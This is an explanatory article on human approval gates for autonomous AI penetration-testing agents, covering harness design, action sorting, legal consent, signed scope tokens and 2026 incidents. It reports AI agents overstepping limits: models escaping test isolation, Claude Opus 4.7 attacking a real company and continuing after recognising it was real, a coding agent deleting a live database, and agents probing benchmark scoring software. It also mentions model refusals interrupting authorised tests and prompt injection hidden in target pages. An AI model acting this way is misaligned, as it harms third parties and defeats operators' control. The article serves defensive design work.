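# Human approval gates for autonomous security-testing agents

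## What autonomous security-testing agents do and what an approval gate is

An autonomous security-testing agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of an authorised security test by running tools itself. It does all or part of a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find and prove its weaknesses. Some steps can crash a server, damage data or expose private records, so the system's owner may want a person to approve or reject them first. An approval gate is a point at which the harness, the software around the AI model, blocks an action until a named person (the approver) allows it.

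### The stages of a penetration test

*CHECK penetration testing*, a guidance page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a penetration test to a health check that catches high blood pressure while it can still be treated. Both are meant to find problems early, but a penetration test, unlike a blood-pressure reading, can damage what it examines, so the work starts with paperwork.

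The tester and the owner first agree the scope, meaning the systems, methods and hours that the owner authorises. NCC Group's *The seven phases of a penetration test* describes a scoping call that settles what the test includes, how large the system is and what limits apply. The testing firm also asks clients to mention any separate test environment, since testing carries some inherent risk. The standard American guide, Special Publication 800-115 from the US standards institute NIST (2008), is meant to help organisations plan tests and analyse their results. DTI Techs' *Phases of the penetration testing process* quotes the guide's description of the planning phase, in which management finalises and documents its approval and no testing takes place.

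The next step is reconnaissance, in which the tester lists the machines on the network, the services they run and their software versions, looking for known or likely weaknesses. This is mostly harmless, but Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that large network scans can degrade critical services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would.

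During exploitation, the tester uses a weakness to gain access, data or control. A typical exploit is SQL injection, in which the tester types database commands into a web form meant for ordinary text. If the form passes the commands to the database, the tester can read its contents, and a careless command can also change records or delete tables. A successful exploit often exposes machines that were not visible from outside, so the tester repeats reconnaissance from the new position. Lazarus Alliance's *What Is NIST Special Publication 800-115* describes the guide's phases as circular for this reason.

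The tester then removes traces of the work, restores the systems and writes the report. Each finding is a claim that a particular weakness exists, with evidence and a severity rating. If a finding concerns another organisation's system, the UK government's guide *Penetration testing* (2016) tells the team to contact that organisation's security lead or pass the matter to the NCSC. The owner then remediates the weakness by installing a patch, changing a setting or disconnecting the system. In a retest, the tester tries the same exploit again to see whether the fix works.

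All this is slow when humans do it. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, an organisation may wait up to six weeks for a tester, the testing alone then takes six to ten days, and the report and any retest cost extra. If the organisation changes its software every day, the report will describe a version it has already replaced.

### The agent loop and the harness

A language model on its own produces only text. To test anything, it needs a harness, which gives it tools, enforces limits and keeps logs. The model proposes a command, such as a scan of one server for open ports. The harness runs the scan, and the model reads the result, which might show an outdated login service, then proposes the next command. This loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or something else stops it.

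*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. The important boundary for placing a gate is between action selection and execution, because the harness can discard a mistaken exploit while it is still text, but not after the command has reached the target.

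Harness software can already correct a model's commands before they run. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around Metasploit, a widely used library of ready-made scanning and attack modules. The paper found that the model often named modules that did not exist. When asked to list the user accounts on a login service, for instance, it proposed a plausible path in the library's exploit section, but the real module was among the scanners under another name. The harness therefore checks each proposed path against a database of 3,253 valid modules. It takes the last part of the path, finds the closest real name by counting how many characters differ, and substitutes that module. It also fills in missing settings before the command runs.

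This correction makes the agent more reliable, but the command that runs may differ from the one the model proposed. A gate therefore has to come after the correction, or the harness could run a command that the approver didn't approve.

DarkMoon, a free open-source testing platform, uses the same boundary to restrict the agent's tools. Help Net Security's *DarkMoon* describes a component that communicates with the model and plans, and a separate server that keeps an allow-list of tools and workflows and runs them inside an isolated container. The container holds more than fifty security utilities. The agent can't use a new tool until someone installs it, registers it with the server and exposes it to the planner. The user sets the scope at the start of each run as a list of targets, domains or address ranges.

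Mehdi Boutayeb, the project's lead maintainer, says that the model "never executes arbitrary commands directly". This is a claim about the design, which limits the agent to approved tools. One of them is sqlmap, which automates SQL injection. An allow-list specifies which tools the agent may use, but not whether it should use them on a particular target at a particular time.

### Four ways to involve a person

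Shahriar and colleagues grade security agents from level 0, which only recommends actions, to level 3, which works from start to finish with little or no human intervention. They stress that the level describes how much authority a system has, not how capable its model is. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action. The owner can therefore choose how much to involve people, and four arrangements cover most of the choices.

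A person can approve each action before the agent runs it. PentestGPT, an early testing agent, works this way, according to *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026). The reviewer sees everything the agent does, but the agent can work only as fast as the reviewer can check its actions.

A person can approve selected steps and let the rest run. DarkMoon comes close to this. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, the platform holds back its agents for cloud accounts, databases, password stores and similar targets until a concrete piece of evidence points to such a target or the user authorises them. If evidence triggers the release, no person has made the decision, and the evidence comes from the system under test.

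A person can watch an agent's run and stop it. Lin and colleagues did this when they ran AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A member of the research team followed the agents' actions at all times and could end the session, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network for trouble. No agent left its scope. Still, their own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours at a stretch with as many as eight sub-agents working at once, which is a lot for one observer to follow. Stopping a run also can't undo a command that has already been executed.

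Finally, the owner can leave the agent alone until it reports. APT-Agent selects its tactics, generates its commands and interprets their output with minimal human intervention. Li and colleagues tested it on Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, where the worst outcome is a restart. Giving an agent the same freedom on a hospital's network would be riskier.

### What counts as an approval gate

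An approval gate is easy to confuse with three other controls: standing approvals, hard limits and after-the-fact reviews. Suppose an agent testing a hospital's network proposes an exploit against the server that holds the staff rota. With an approval gate, the harness holds the command until the head of IT security allows it. A standing approval is permission given beforehand for a defined class of actions, such as scanning office computers at night, so the agent can run those scans without a pause. With a hard limit, the harness refuses certain commands, such as any aimed at an infusion pump, even when the head of IT security asks for them. An after-the-fact review, such as reading the log the next morning, can catch an error and improve the next run, but it comes too late to prevent the error.

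The model's own refusals are not hard limits. Lin and colleagues found that two existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the university task outright, while ARTEMIS carried it out using the same underlying models. Refusals also interrupt legitimate work. In DarkMoon's own tests, the developer's safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 interrupted an assessment partway through. An owner who wants to rule out certain actions has to build the limit into the harness.

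### What the agents can do in late 2026, and at what cost

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the Astra models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools.

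The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI describes as "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown weaknesses in widely used products, but failed most of the firm's medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top tier.

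Most commissioned tests are more routine than this, and two studies show roughly what they cost. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran ordinary coding agents, with no special security components, on 104 practice web applications. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) covers a practice company network with deliberate weaknesses.

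| Task | Model | Time and cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Median 15.4 hours, $168 | Help Net Security |
| Take over Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Median 42.6 hours, $429 | Help Net Security |
| 104 practice web applications, 92.3% solved on average | GPT-5.5 | Median 54 seconds each, about $70 for the set | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Practice company network, 31 confirmed findings | Claude Opus 4.8 | $112.40 | *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* |
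| One typical web application with DarkMoon | Claude Opus | About $10, by the maintainer's estimate | Help Net Security |

These sums cover little beyond the use of the model. For the practice company network, the study estimates that a junior human tester would cost $1,200 to $2,400, but it calls the comparison illustrative because a human also brings judgment and advice on repairs. The Infosecurity Magazine piece, whose author tried many of the new tools, calls AI testing "horrendously expensive", but it counts commercial licences and the hardware for self-hosted models, which the price of a ten-dollar scan doesn't include. None of these figures includes the approver's time.

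Older results are now mainly of historical interest because scores quickly go out of date. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that one version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of ten human professionals and the other outscored half of them. They put the cost of certain versions at $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but did not claim that figure for the top scorer. Dhakal and colleagues found that the same plain coding agent solved 67.3% of the web tasks with GPT-5 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5.

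The timings affect the choice of arrangement more than the prices do. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the agent made about 23 tool calls per task (4,718 calls over two passes of 104 tasks). An approver who spent half a minute on each call would need more than eleven minutes for a task that typically took the agent less than one. Long runs can also continue after approvers go home. In a 15-hour run that starts at 9 a.m., an approval request made at 11 p.m. may wait until someone comes to work.

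### Where a gate can stand

If a person cannot approve every step, the gates have to go where a mistake would do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse. Based on the stages of the test, four places seem to fit.

One approval gate comes before the run, when the approver confirms the targets, methods and hours. This is the traditional management sign-off, except that the harness can now enforce it by blocking the run until it is approved. Another gate comes after the model proposes a live exploit and before the exploit is executed, when the approver decides whether the agent may take that action on that system at that time.

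A gate can also require approval before a finding enters the record. Agents report weaknesses that do not exist. In the university study, 55% of the findings from one version of ARTEMIS were valid, and 82% from the other, while most of the human testers submitted no invalid findings. A false finding sends staff to repair something that works. The last place for a gate is before the agent applies a fix, because a bad patch can take down a service that the exploit left running.

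## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

An agent may issue dozens of scans, logins and database queries before its first live exploit. The owner must decide in advance which of these run under a standing approval, which wait at an approval gate and which the harness refuses under a hard limit.

### A sorting procedure

The owner's security team can sort the actions in five steps before the first run.

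1. List every action the harness can run. Describe each one as a command together with the kind of system it will touch.
2. Put an action under a hard limit if the test doesn't need it, or if the owner would not accept its worst outcome whoever asked for it. Wiping a disk is an example.
3. Ask six questions about each remaining action. Can the team undo it before the damage spreads? How much could a mistake damage? Could it affect anyone outside the organisation? Would it give the agent more access? Would it expose personal data? Is the team sure what the target is and who owns it?
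4. Give the action a standing approval if all six answers are reassuring. If one is not, look for a technical limit that changes the answer, such as a time limit on a query. If no limit does, put the action behind a gate.
5. Set the harness to hold anything that is not on the list.

An agent often writes new scripts during a test, so the team can't classify them all in advance. Lenny Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, which the training organisation SANS has published in summary, recommends that a person inspect the code and approve each run when the team can't predict what it will do.

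Each entry has to include the kind of system because the same command can be safe on one machine and dangerous on another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, would let an agent bombard a program with malformed input unsupervised if the program runs in isolation. The agent could also run exploits on an isolated replica within set limits, but it would need a person's approval to scan or exploit live systems. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) similarly grades the actions of agents that manage servers. These agents need approval to delete anything on development machines and can't delete anything on production machines.

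The agent should not decide which of its own actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, leaves that decision to the system's designers or operators. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* goes further and advises against relying on any language model exposed to the same untrusted material as the request it is rating. For example, a page on the target server might describe the machine as a disposable practice system. A model could then rate a deletion as low-risk and let it through, but a fixed rule that looks up the server's address would still hold the command for approval.

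### Six criteria, each with a hard case

Zeltser's test for whether an action is reversible is to list every change it makes and ask whether the agent can undo each one in the same system, with the authority it already has. Restoring from a backup doesn't count, because it depends on someone having saved a good copy. He classes killing a stuck program on a server as a deletion, even if the server restarts it within seconds, because whatever the program held in memory is gone, and if an intruder planted the program, that memory may be the only evidence.

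*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The data could be recovered only because the platform had kept a snapshot. A harness can enforce reversibility by requiring the undo step in advance. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a defensive agent that must write a reversal script for every action it proposes and can run only reversible actions on its own. I would trust such a script only after testing it on a replica.

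A read-only query changes no data, but it can overload an old server. If the agent searches a large table for a word and the column has no index, the server has to read every row. A modern machine might cope, but an old one may become very slow, with staff requests queuing behind the search. Cancelling the query frees the server but doesn't recover the time staff have lost. Lin and colleagues gave the same warning about large network scans. The team therefore needs to consider load as well as changes when deciding which actions require approval. With a row limit and a ten-second timeout, most queries would be able to run without approval, which would be required only for servers the team knows to be fragile.

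Effects on third parties are easy to miss because they often happen outside the system under test. An agent that checks a purchasing form may submit a test order, which adds a row to the owner's database. The agent can later remove that row, but the form may also email a supplier, and nobody can undo that. The order is then both a change and a message, so the stricter of the two settings applies under Zeltser's rule for combined actions. The team can apply that rule only if it knows what the form triggers.

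Gain of privilege is hard to gate because gaining access is much of the purpose of a penetration test. It helps to distinguish access to the target from control over the harness. An agent that becomes an administrator on a target server is doing its job, but its next commands can reach further, so the approver should decide whether it continues. A change to the agent's own permissions should fall under a hard limit, though it can look like an ordinary file edit. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets coding agents edit project files freely but makes them ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. That directory contains the shell profile, a list of commands that runs when the user opens a terminal, and adding a single line to it could alter what the agent may do.

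An agent that has found an SQL injection can prove it by requesting the database's version number, counting the customers or downloading the whole customer table. All three are reads, but only the download exposes personal data. It may also send the records outside the organisation, because the harness passes the result to the model, which another company may host. The version and count queries can run without approval, but any query that returns names should wait for a person's approval. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) also calls for masking personal data in prompts, logs and reports. The masking has to happen before the result reaches the model.

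Finally, the team may not know whether a target is in scope. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a scope that covers every subdomain of example.com except staging.example.com. The agent then finds internal-staging.example.com, which the wording allows but the owner may have meant to exclude. The paper proposes a component that estimates the probability that a target is in scope. A score near the middle, such as an illustrative 0.55, would send the question to a person. A web redirect can also take an agent out of scope. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that if the scope exists only in the prompt, the client may learn of the breach from the report.

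### Where published schemes disagree

Most published schemes agree that a person should approve dangerous actions, but they draw the line in different places.

The SANS matrix sorts actions into Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. For each class in each workflow, a security leader picks one of five levels, from manual work to independent action with a later audit, by weighing how far a mistake could spread against how fast someone could reverse it. The matrix leaves most of these choices to the leader, but Zeltser gives specific advice for agents that read untrusted content, because an attacker can hide instructions there (prompt injection). For these agents, Zeltser advises approval or manual work, or at least tighter limits, for every class whose mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. This advice applies to penetration-testing agents because everything the target returns is untrusted.

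Two pages of AWS guidance conflict on small changes. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into autonomous, notify and approve tiers, and puts low-risk, reversible actions in the autonomous tier. The page on critical decisions lets read-only operations run freely but recommends one reviewer for low-risk writes. Creating a removable test account would therefore need a reviewer only under the second page. The notify tier isn't a gate, because the action goes ahead while the operator is notified.

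The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is stricter about penetration tests. Its best-practice article calls for a blocklist of destructive commands that nobody can bypass, and for human approval of anything ambiguous, high-risk or post-exploitation, meaning any step after the agent has broken in. Another of its articles, *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, places the whole agent in a grid of read and write access against low, medium and high agency, which is too coarse for sorting commands. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) asks whether organisations need a clear taxonomy of autonomy levels. Zeltser quotes him asking whether one system might need different levels for different actions, which is how the SANS matrix works.

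Vendors publish their own lists of actions that need approval. Jha writes in *Human-in-the-loop security* that his company Strobes's product always asks for approval before writing to a database, deleting or overwriting files on a host, or performing destructive Git operations such as deleting a branch. It also asks before sending destructive web requests to systems tagged as production and before writing to any cloud account not tagged as test. Writes to an untagged cloud account therefore need approval, but destructive requests to a production website that someone forgot to tag apparently don't.

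Jha also describes rules that approve whole categories of action in advance, by tool, risk level, target or tag. He insists that the listed gates "don't turn off", but does not explain what happens when a rule covers one of them. AWS warns against standing approvals that cover every operation of a type without restricting its parameters. It recommends tying each approval to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource.

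Terra Security's *AI Pentesting Guardrails* describes three groups of actions, much like the ones used here. The company claims that its agents do reconnaissance and non-destructive tests on their own, and that a person approves database writes and anything that could affect availability or touch sensitive data. It also claims to forbid some actions but doesn't name them, although it advises buyers to ask vendors which specific actions need approval.

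The table applies each scheme's wording to four actions on a live system.

| Action | SANS matrix | AWS | Cloud Security Alliance | Strobes, according to Jha | Terra Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy read-only query on an old server | Can run freely; the leader decides | Runs freely | Waits if judged high-risk | Runs freely | Waits if it could affect availability |
| Create a removable account after an exploit | Waits, or runs within set limits | Depends on the page | Waits | Waits if it writes to a database | Waits |
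| Read customer records after an exploit | Can run freely on a narrow set of data | Runs freely | Waits | Runs freely | Waits |
| Delete a database table | Waits | Waits, with stricter approval | Never runs | Waits | Waits |

I agree with the Alliance on deletion, because a tester can prove that a table is open to deletion without deleting it. But the Alliance's blocklist can miss destructive commands if the harness only looks for particular ones. The article's example for databases is DROP TABLE, but a DELETE command with no condition empties the same table. A safer harness would allow only known read commands through an exploited database connection.

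The disagreement over reads matters more in practice because agents issue so many of them. A rule that lets all reads run freely would allow both a query that overloads a system and a download of customer records. Before adopting any of these schemes, the owner should classify reads by the load they create and the data they return.

More specific standards are in progress. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* is still at version 0.1.0 but already contains 173 requirements, including some on impact classification and approval gates. The Cloud Security Alliance has also published a standard that classifies types of automated test and degrees of autonomy.

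### When a gate is worth its cost

Some actions fall between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. For these, a simple expected-value calculation can help. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that the approver catches the harm, and L the loss if nobody does. Without a gate, the expected loss per request is p × L. With a gate, the approver stops a share d of the harmful requests, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The gate therefore saves p × d × L per request, and it is worth having when

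p × d × L > the cost of review and delay.

In this example, with invented figures, each review costs $50, counting the approver's time and the agent's wait. For an exploit on an important live server, with p = 0.002, d = 0.5 and L = $500,000, the gate saves 0.002 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $500 per request, ten times its cost. For a settings change on a minor test machine, with p = 0.0005, d = 0.5 and L = $2,000, the gate saves $0.50 per request, one hundredth of its cost.

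The result for the exploit would hold even if the approver caught only a tenth of the harmful requests, because the gate would still save $100 each time. But gating a hundred of the settings changes would cost $5,000 to save $50, and the extra requests would tire the approver, lowering d for the exploits.

The formula also shows when a technical limit is better than a gate. Suppose the heavy query on the old server has p = 0.01, d = 0.5 and L = $20,000. Review saves $100 on average, so the query should wait. If a ten-second timeout cuts the possible loss to $500, review saves only $2.50 and the query can run without approval. The timeout costs almost nothing and works even when no reviewer is awake.

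### Objections to the rule

Nobody knows p for a new agent. T Y and Nath found that existing evaluation frameworks do not completely evaluate AI penetration-testing systems. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on server administration, comes closer to measuring p. A review of action logs from 515 trials flagged 27 actions, of which 22 probed the benchmark's own scoring software and three were destructive file operations. Dividing three by 515 would not give p, because one trial contains many actions and the review may have missed some. *InfraBench* also states that the counts are not a calibrated risk rate.

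The owner needs to know only whether p is above the break-even point, which is the cost of review divided by d × L. With the invented figures, that is 1 in 5,000 for the exploit and 1 in 20 for the settings change. If an action has run n times without harm, a standard rule of thumb puts its true rate of harm below 3/n with 95% confidence. The owner could therefore stop requiring approval for the settings change after 60 harmless runs, but would need 15,000 to do the same for the exploit. Most owners will never reach that number, so the exploit will still need approval.

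This arithmetic makes some published thresholds look lenient. A sample row in the SANS matrix would let an agent disconnect workstations by itself, within limits, after three months of accurate decisions. If the agent correctly disconnected 40 machines in that time, we could conclude only that its error rate is probably below 7.5%. That may be good enough for an action the help desk can reverse in minutes, but it would be far too loose for a live exploit.

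A clean record is also evidence only about conditions like those in which the agent earned it. Zeltser would revisit the decision after a significant change of model, and a target that hides instructions for the agent can raise p even if the model stays the same. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) proposes measures such as an Unsafe Action Rate, which an owner could calculate from the agent's logs. Until the owner has such data for the current model, the sensible default is to require approval for any action where a mistake would do serious damage.

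Another objection is that harm to people should not have a price. I think this is right. If an exploit could stop a patient's monitor, no saving in review time justifies running it without approval. The owner should gate or forbid such actions during the sorting and use the formula only where the worst plausible loss is money or working time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets no prices. It requires approval when the consequence is high or the action is hard to reverse, as long as there is time for an informed review. Under its rule, a named owner must decide what counts as high and record the threshold.

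The objection I find hardest to answer is that harmless steps can add up to harm. Suppose an agent tries a password on the account that runs the nightly backup. One wrong guess does nothing, so its L in the formula is tiny and the agent can proceed without approval. But many systems lock an account after several wrong guesses, so five such attempts could make the backup fail and cause a serious outage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can chain actions in unexpected ways that turn minor errors into major problems.

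One approach is to judge each action together with the actions that came before it. *AgentTrust* (2026) defines a checker that takes the agent's history as well as the proposed action, then allows, warns, blocks or asks for review. In the password example, the harness could count failed logins per account and hold the next attempt before the account locks. The owner can also put gates where the agent moves to a different kind of activity, as the Cloud Security Alliance does by requiring approval after the agent breaks in. The approver can then review the whole chain of actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds an automatic stop that hands the incident to a person after repeated failures or refusals.

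All of these need a history that covers every agent in the run. If eight sub-agents each try one password on the same account, eight separate counters show one attempt each, and the account still locks. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* for assessing each deployed combination of capabilities, because parts that work together can do things, and fail in ways, that the separate parts do not reveal. A shared counter solves the password case, but someone has to think of lockouts beforehand. For combinations nobody has foreseen, the owner has to rely on narrow scope, limits on total activity and a person who can stop the run.

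## Approving the targets before the agent starts

At the first approval gate, the owner confirms the scope, which also makes the test legal. An approver who later allows an exploit can choose only among actions the owner has already authorised, and can't add systems to the scope.

### Consent and the law

A penetration tester and a criminal may run the same commands against the same server. The legal difference between them is mostly consent.

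In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The person doesn't have to damage or copy anything. The maximum sentence is two years. It rises to ten years for unauthorised acts that intentionally or recklessly impair a computer, and to life for those that seriously endanger human life or health.

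Under section 17 of the Act, access is unauthorised unless the person gaining it is entitled to control that kind of access or has consent from someone who is. A tester may therefore have no protection if the manager who signed the approval was not entitled to control the access. Consent also covers only the kind of access it was given for, so an owner who agrees to a scan has not agreed to a download of the customer table.

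The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and so obtains information. It also covers intentional damage, and it applies to almost any machine on the internet. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The officer was entitled to use the database, so the court held that he had not exceeded his access, whatever his motive. The test was which areas of the system he could enter. The court left open whether a contract can set those limits or only technical barriers can. An authorisation that lists systems is therefore clearer than one that describes a purpose, and clearer still if technical controls enforce the list.

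Since 2022, US Department of Justice policy has directed federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a system's owner from suing.

Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and legislators wrote them long before software could choose its own targets. If an agent accesses a third party's server by mistake, its operator may not have committed a crime, because they didn't know. That defence gets much weaker once someone notices and lets the agent continue.

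### Rules of engagement and who signs them

The owner usually consents by signing a document called the rules of engagement. NIST's Special Publication 800-115 includes a template, which covers the people on both sides, the testing schedule, the addresses the team may and may not test, the permitted techniques, the handling of data, and what to do if something goes wrong.

Under NIST's definition, the rules of engagement authorize the team to carry out the activities they describe without asking again. If the owner wants the agent to pause before a live exploit, the owner has to write that into the rules. Otherwise, the testing firm can reasonably assume that it already has permission.

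NIST's template asks for signatures from at least the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management, such as its chief information officer. The person who can authorise a test is often not the person who knows the systems. A director may not know which server handles payments, for example, and the IT contractor who does may have no power to consent to an attack on it. The person who runs the systems should therefore check the target list before the person with authority signs it. A hospital also needs a signatory who can speak for patient care.

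### Shared servers and suppliers' systems

A small shop's website may share a server with two hundred others. The shop can consent to tests of its own pages, but not to a scan that slows down the other sites or an exploit that takes over the server, because the hosting company controls the server. If the scope lists the server's IP address, it covers every site on the machine. Listing a web address such as https://shop.example.com/ limits the scope to the shop's site, although heavy testing of that site can still affect the others.

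A company that rents payroll software may be able to let a tester log in to its account, if the contract allows it. But it needs the supplier's written consent to test the program itself, because the supplier owns the program and usually serves other customers from it. Some large cloud providers give part of that consent in advance. Amazon Web Services, for example, publishes a list of services that customers can test without asking first if they rent them, but it forbids floods of traffic unless the customer arranges them separately.

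An agent can move from an approved target to an unapproved one without detecting the change. While testing the company's website, for example, it may find a password for a supplier's payroll service and log in, even though the company had no right to authorise an attack on the supplier. The rules of engagement should therefore state whether the agent may use credentials it finds, and on which systems.

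### Turning the signature into a limit

Someone has to convert the signed PDF of approved targets into a list that the harness can enforce, because the PDF alone doesn't restrict the agent. An error at this step can let the agent test systems that nobody approved.

In September 2026, Joas Antonio dos Santos, an independent researcher in São Paulo, proposed a way to approve targets before the agent starts. His *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* argues that researchers measure whether agents can break in but neglect whether a client could rely on them. The paper defines five properties that a harness should guarantee. One is enforced authorisation, under which the scope is a signed grant that the agent can narrow during a run but never widen. Three others concern the evidence for findings and their severity, and the fifth concerns the audit log.

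Dos Santos developed NeuroSploit, the open-source harness he uses to illustrate the framework, and declares this as a competing interest. He rated NeuroSploit against four other systems himself and recommends that a second person check the ratings. He gave NeuroSploit a partial mark for enforced authorisation. He found no enforced authorisation in the papers or code he examined for the other four, but this doesn't prove that they lack it.

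The grant is a small signed file, or token. The table lists its fields with invented values for a shop's test.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The client's signing key | example-shop-key-2 |
| Audience | The one harness that may use the token | harness-07 |
| Engagement | The test it belongs to | 2026-114 |
| Operator | Who is running the test | j.ortiz |
| Scope | Hosts, address ranges and web address prefixes | https://shop.example.com/ |
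| Ceiling | The most serious kind of action and the highest risk allowed | Read data, medium risk |
| Environment | The kind of system | Production |
| Not before, expiry | When permission starts and ends | 9 Nov 20:00 to 10 Nov 06:00 |
| Nonce | A one-time value that stops anyone reusing the token | A random string |

Before each action, the harness should check that the token's signature is valid, the time falls within the window, the nonce is fresh and the token is meant for this harness. It should then allow the action only if both the token and the harness's local settings permit the target and the type of action. The operator can therefore use the local settings to exclude a fragile server, but not to add one that the client left out.

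Suppose the shop's agent finds admin.example.com during the run. The harness should block any scan of it, regardless of the model's output, because the address isn't in the token. The agent can still list the address for the owner to consider adding. If the agent tries to delete a record on shop.example.com, the harness should block that too, because a deletion exceeds the ceiling.

None of the token's fields lists exclusions, so an owner who enters something broad, such as "every subdomain of example.com", must rely on local settings to keep the agent off the staging server. Naming each host is safer. The token also sets a single ceiling for all targets, so an owner who allows exploits on one server and only scans on another would probably need two tokens. The issuer field identifies a key, so the owner needs a separate record of who controls that key and whether they had authority to sign.

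The current version of NeuroSploit signs tokens with a shared secret, so anyone who can check a token can also create one. If the testing firm holds the secret, it could write its own authorisation. Dos Santos recommends that the client instead sign with a private key, and that the harness hold a public key that can verify signatures but not make them. He also proposes short expiry times and a list of revoked tokens, so that a client can withdraw consent.

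### Six checks and one failure

Dos Santos tested the token on a fixed version of NeuroSploit, in six checks that needed no AI model.

| Case | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid token | Accept | Accepted; the harness printed the grant |
| Token altered after signing | Refuse | Refused |
| Token signed with the wrong key | Refuse | Refused |
| Expired token | Refuse | Flagged as expired |
| Extra host in the local settings, outside the grant | Drop the host | Dropped |
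| Main target outside the grant | Refuse | Scanned |

The last result matters most to an owner. The harness had a valid token for one system and an instruction to test another. It scanned the other system and logged the start of the test as "allow". The token limited where the agent could go next, but nothing checked the main target against the grant when the run began. An auditor who read only the log entry would conclude that the test had permission.

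The fix is to compare the target with the scope once at the start, which dos Santos says the harness needs before anything else. An owner can test any harness for the same gap by asking the testing firm to aim it at a spare machine outside the scope. If the harness sends any traffic to that machine, it has failed.

The expected result for the expired token was a refusal, but the paper reports a flag, which protects the owner only if it stops the run.

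The six checks mostly concern the token. The paper also lists harder cases, such as redirects to another site, addresses written in an unusual format and domain names that point to a new machine mid-run, but does not report testing them. Its main demonstration, a 3.55-hour run against a public practice website, produced 27 findings but used no token. The paper therefore shows that a harness can read a signed scope, but does not show that it will keep an active agent within that scope.

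### Agents that left their scope in 2026

In 2026, AI developers and testers disclosed a series of cases in which agents attacked real organisations during evaluations of the models' abilities. No client had commissioned these evaluations, but the agents worked like any other security-testing agent and could reach more than their operators intended.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that six had led to break-ins at three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each of these runs, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of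 a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that supplied the environment. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company, but missed a little-known domain. The model's instructions had included the fictional target's internal addresses.

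Network isolation would have prevented these attacks, and so would a harness that restricted the agent to those addresses. I doubt an action-level gate would have stopped them. The approval request would have shown the right company name, and an approver who believed the network was sealed would have had little reason to refuse. To spot the problem, the approver would have needed to see the numerical address and who owned it.

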